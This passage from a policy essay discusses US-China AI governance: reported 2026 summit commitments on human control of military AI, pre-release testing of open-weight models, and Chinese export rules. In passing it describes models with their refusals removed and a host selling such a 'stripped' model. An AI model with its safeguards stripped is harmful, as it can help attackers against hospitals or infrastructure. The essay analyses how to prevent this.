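None of these American rules can force a Chinese company to keep its weights private. MacCarthy and Amodei both conclude that testing has to include China. MacCarthy thinks the United States and China can cooperate on narrow technical dangers even while they argue about trade, and notes that they already work together against online scam centres and networks that share child abuse material. Amodei thinks a limited agreement on biological weapons may be possible because China would also suffer from a pandemic.

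In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

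The main result Bessent announced from Shenzhen was that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency said Xi had also called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). None of these reported commitments limits the release of model weights.

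Trump told the leaders at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). That makes a binding treaty unlikely for now, though it may leave room for shared testing methods. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but they still disagree about advanced chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Amodei wants the United States to withhold those chips from China and also win its cooperation on testing, but pressing to withhold the chips could make that cooperation harder to get.

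China may restrict some releases for its own reasons. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an emerging policy of letting developers publish basic models freely, reviewing advanced ones and keeping the most sensitive inside China. The draft export rules fit this description, since they would ban exports of the AI most capable of hacking. The Straits Times reported that the Commerce Ministry's stated reasons include the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure. If the ban covered the model in the hospital case, Chinese law would stop its publication even without an agreement with Washington.

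But China also has reasons to keep publishing open weights. Cheung and Wang say that they help China make up for a shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. Beijing may therefore define the banned category narrowly.

An agreement limited to published weights would be fairly easy to monitor, because a government can't easily hide a release that anyone can download, and the other government can test the model itself. If the two countries agreed to test models with their refusals removed and to wait a few weeks before release, each could check the other's results after the release. That check would come too late to recall a dangerous model, but each country would know that the other could prove it had allowed one to be released.

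Such an agreement would not cover models that a government keeps for its own army, weights that are already public, or releases from other countries. The small American host could keep selling access to last year's stripped model, and only American law could stop it.
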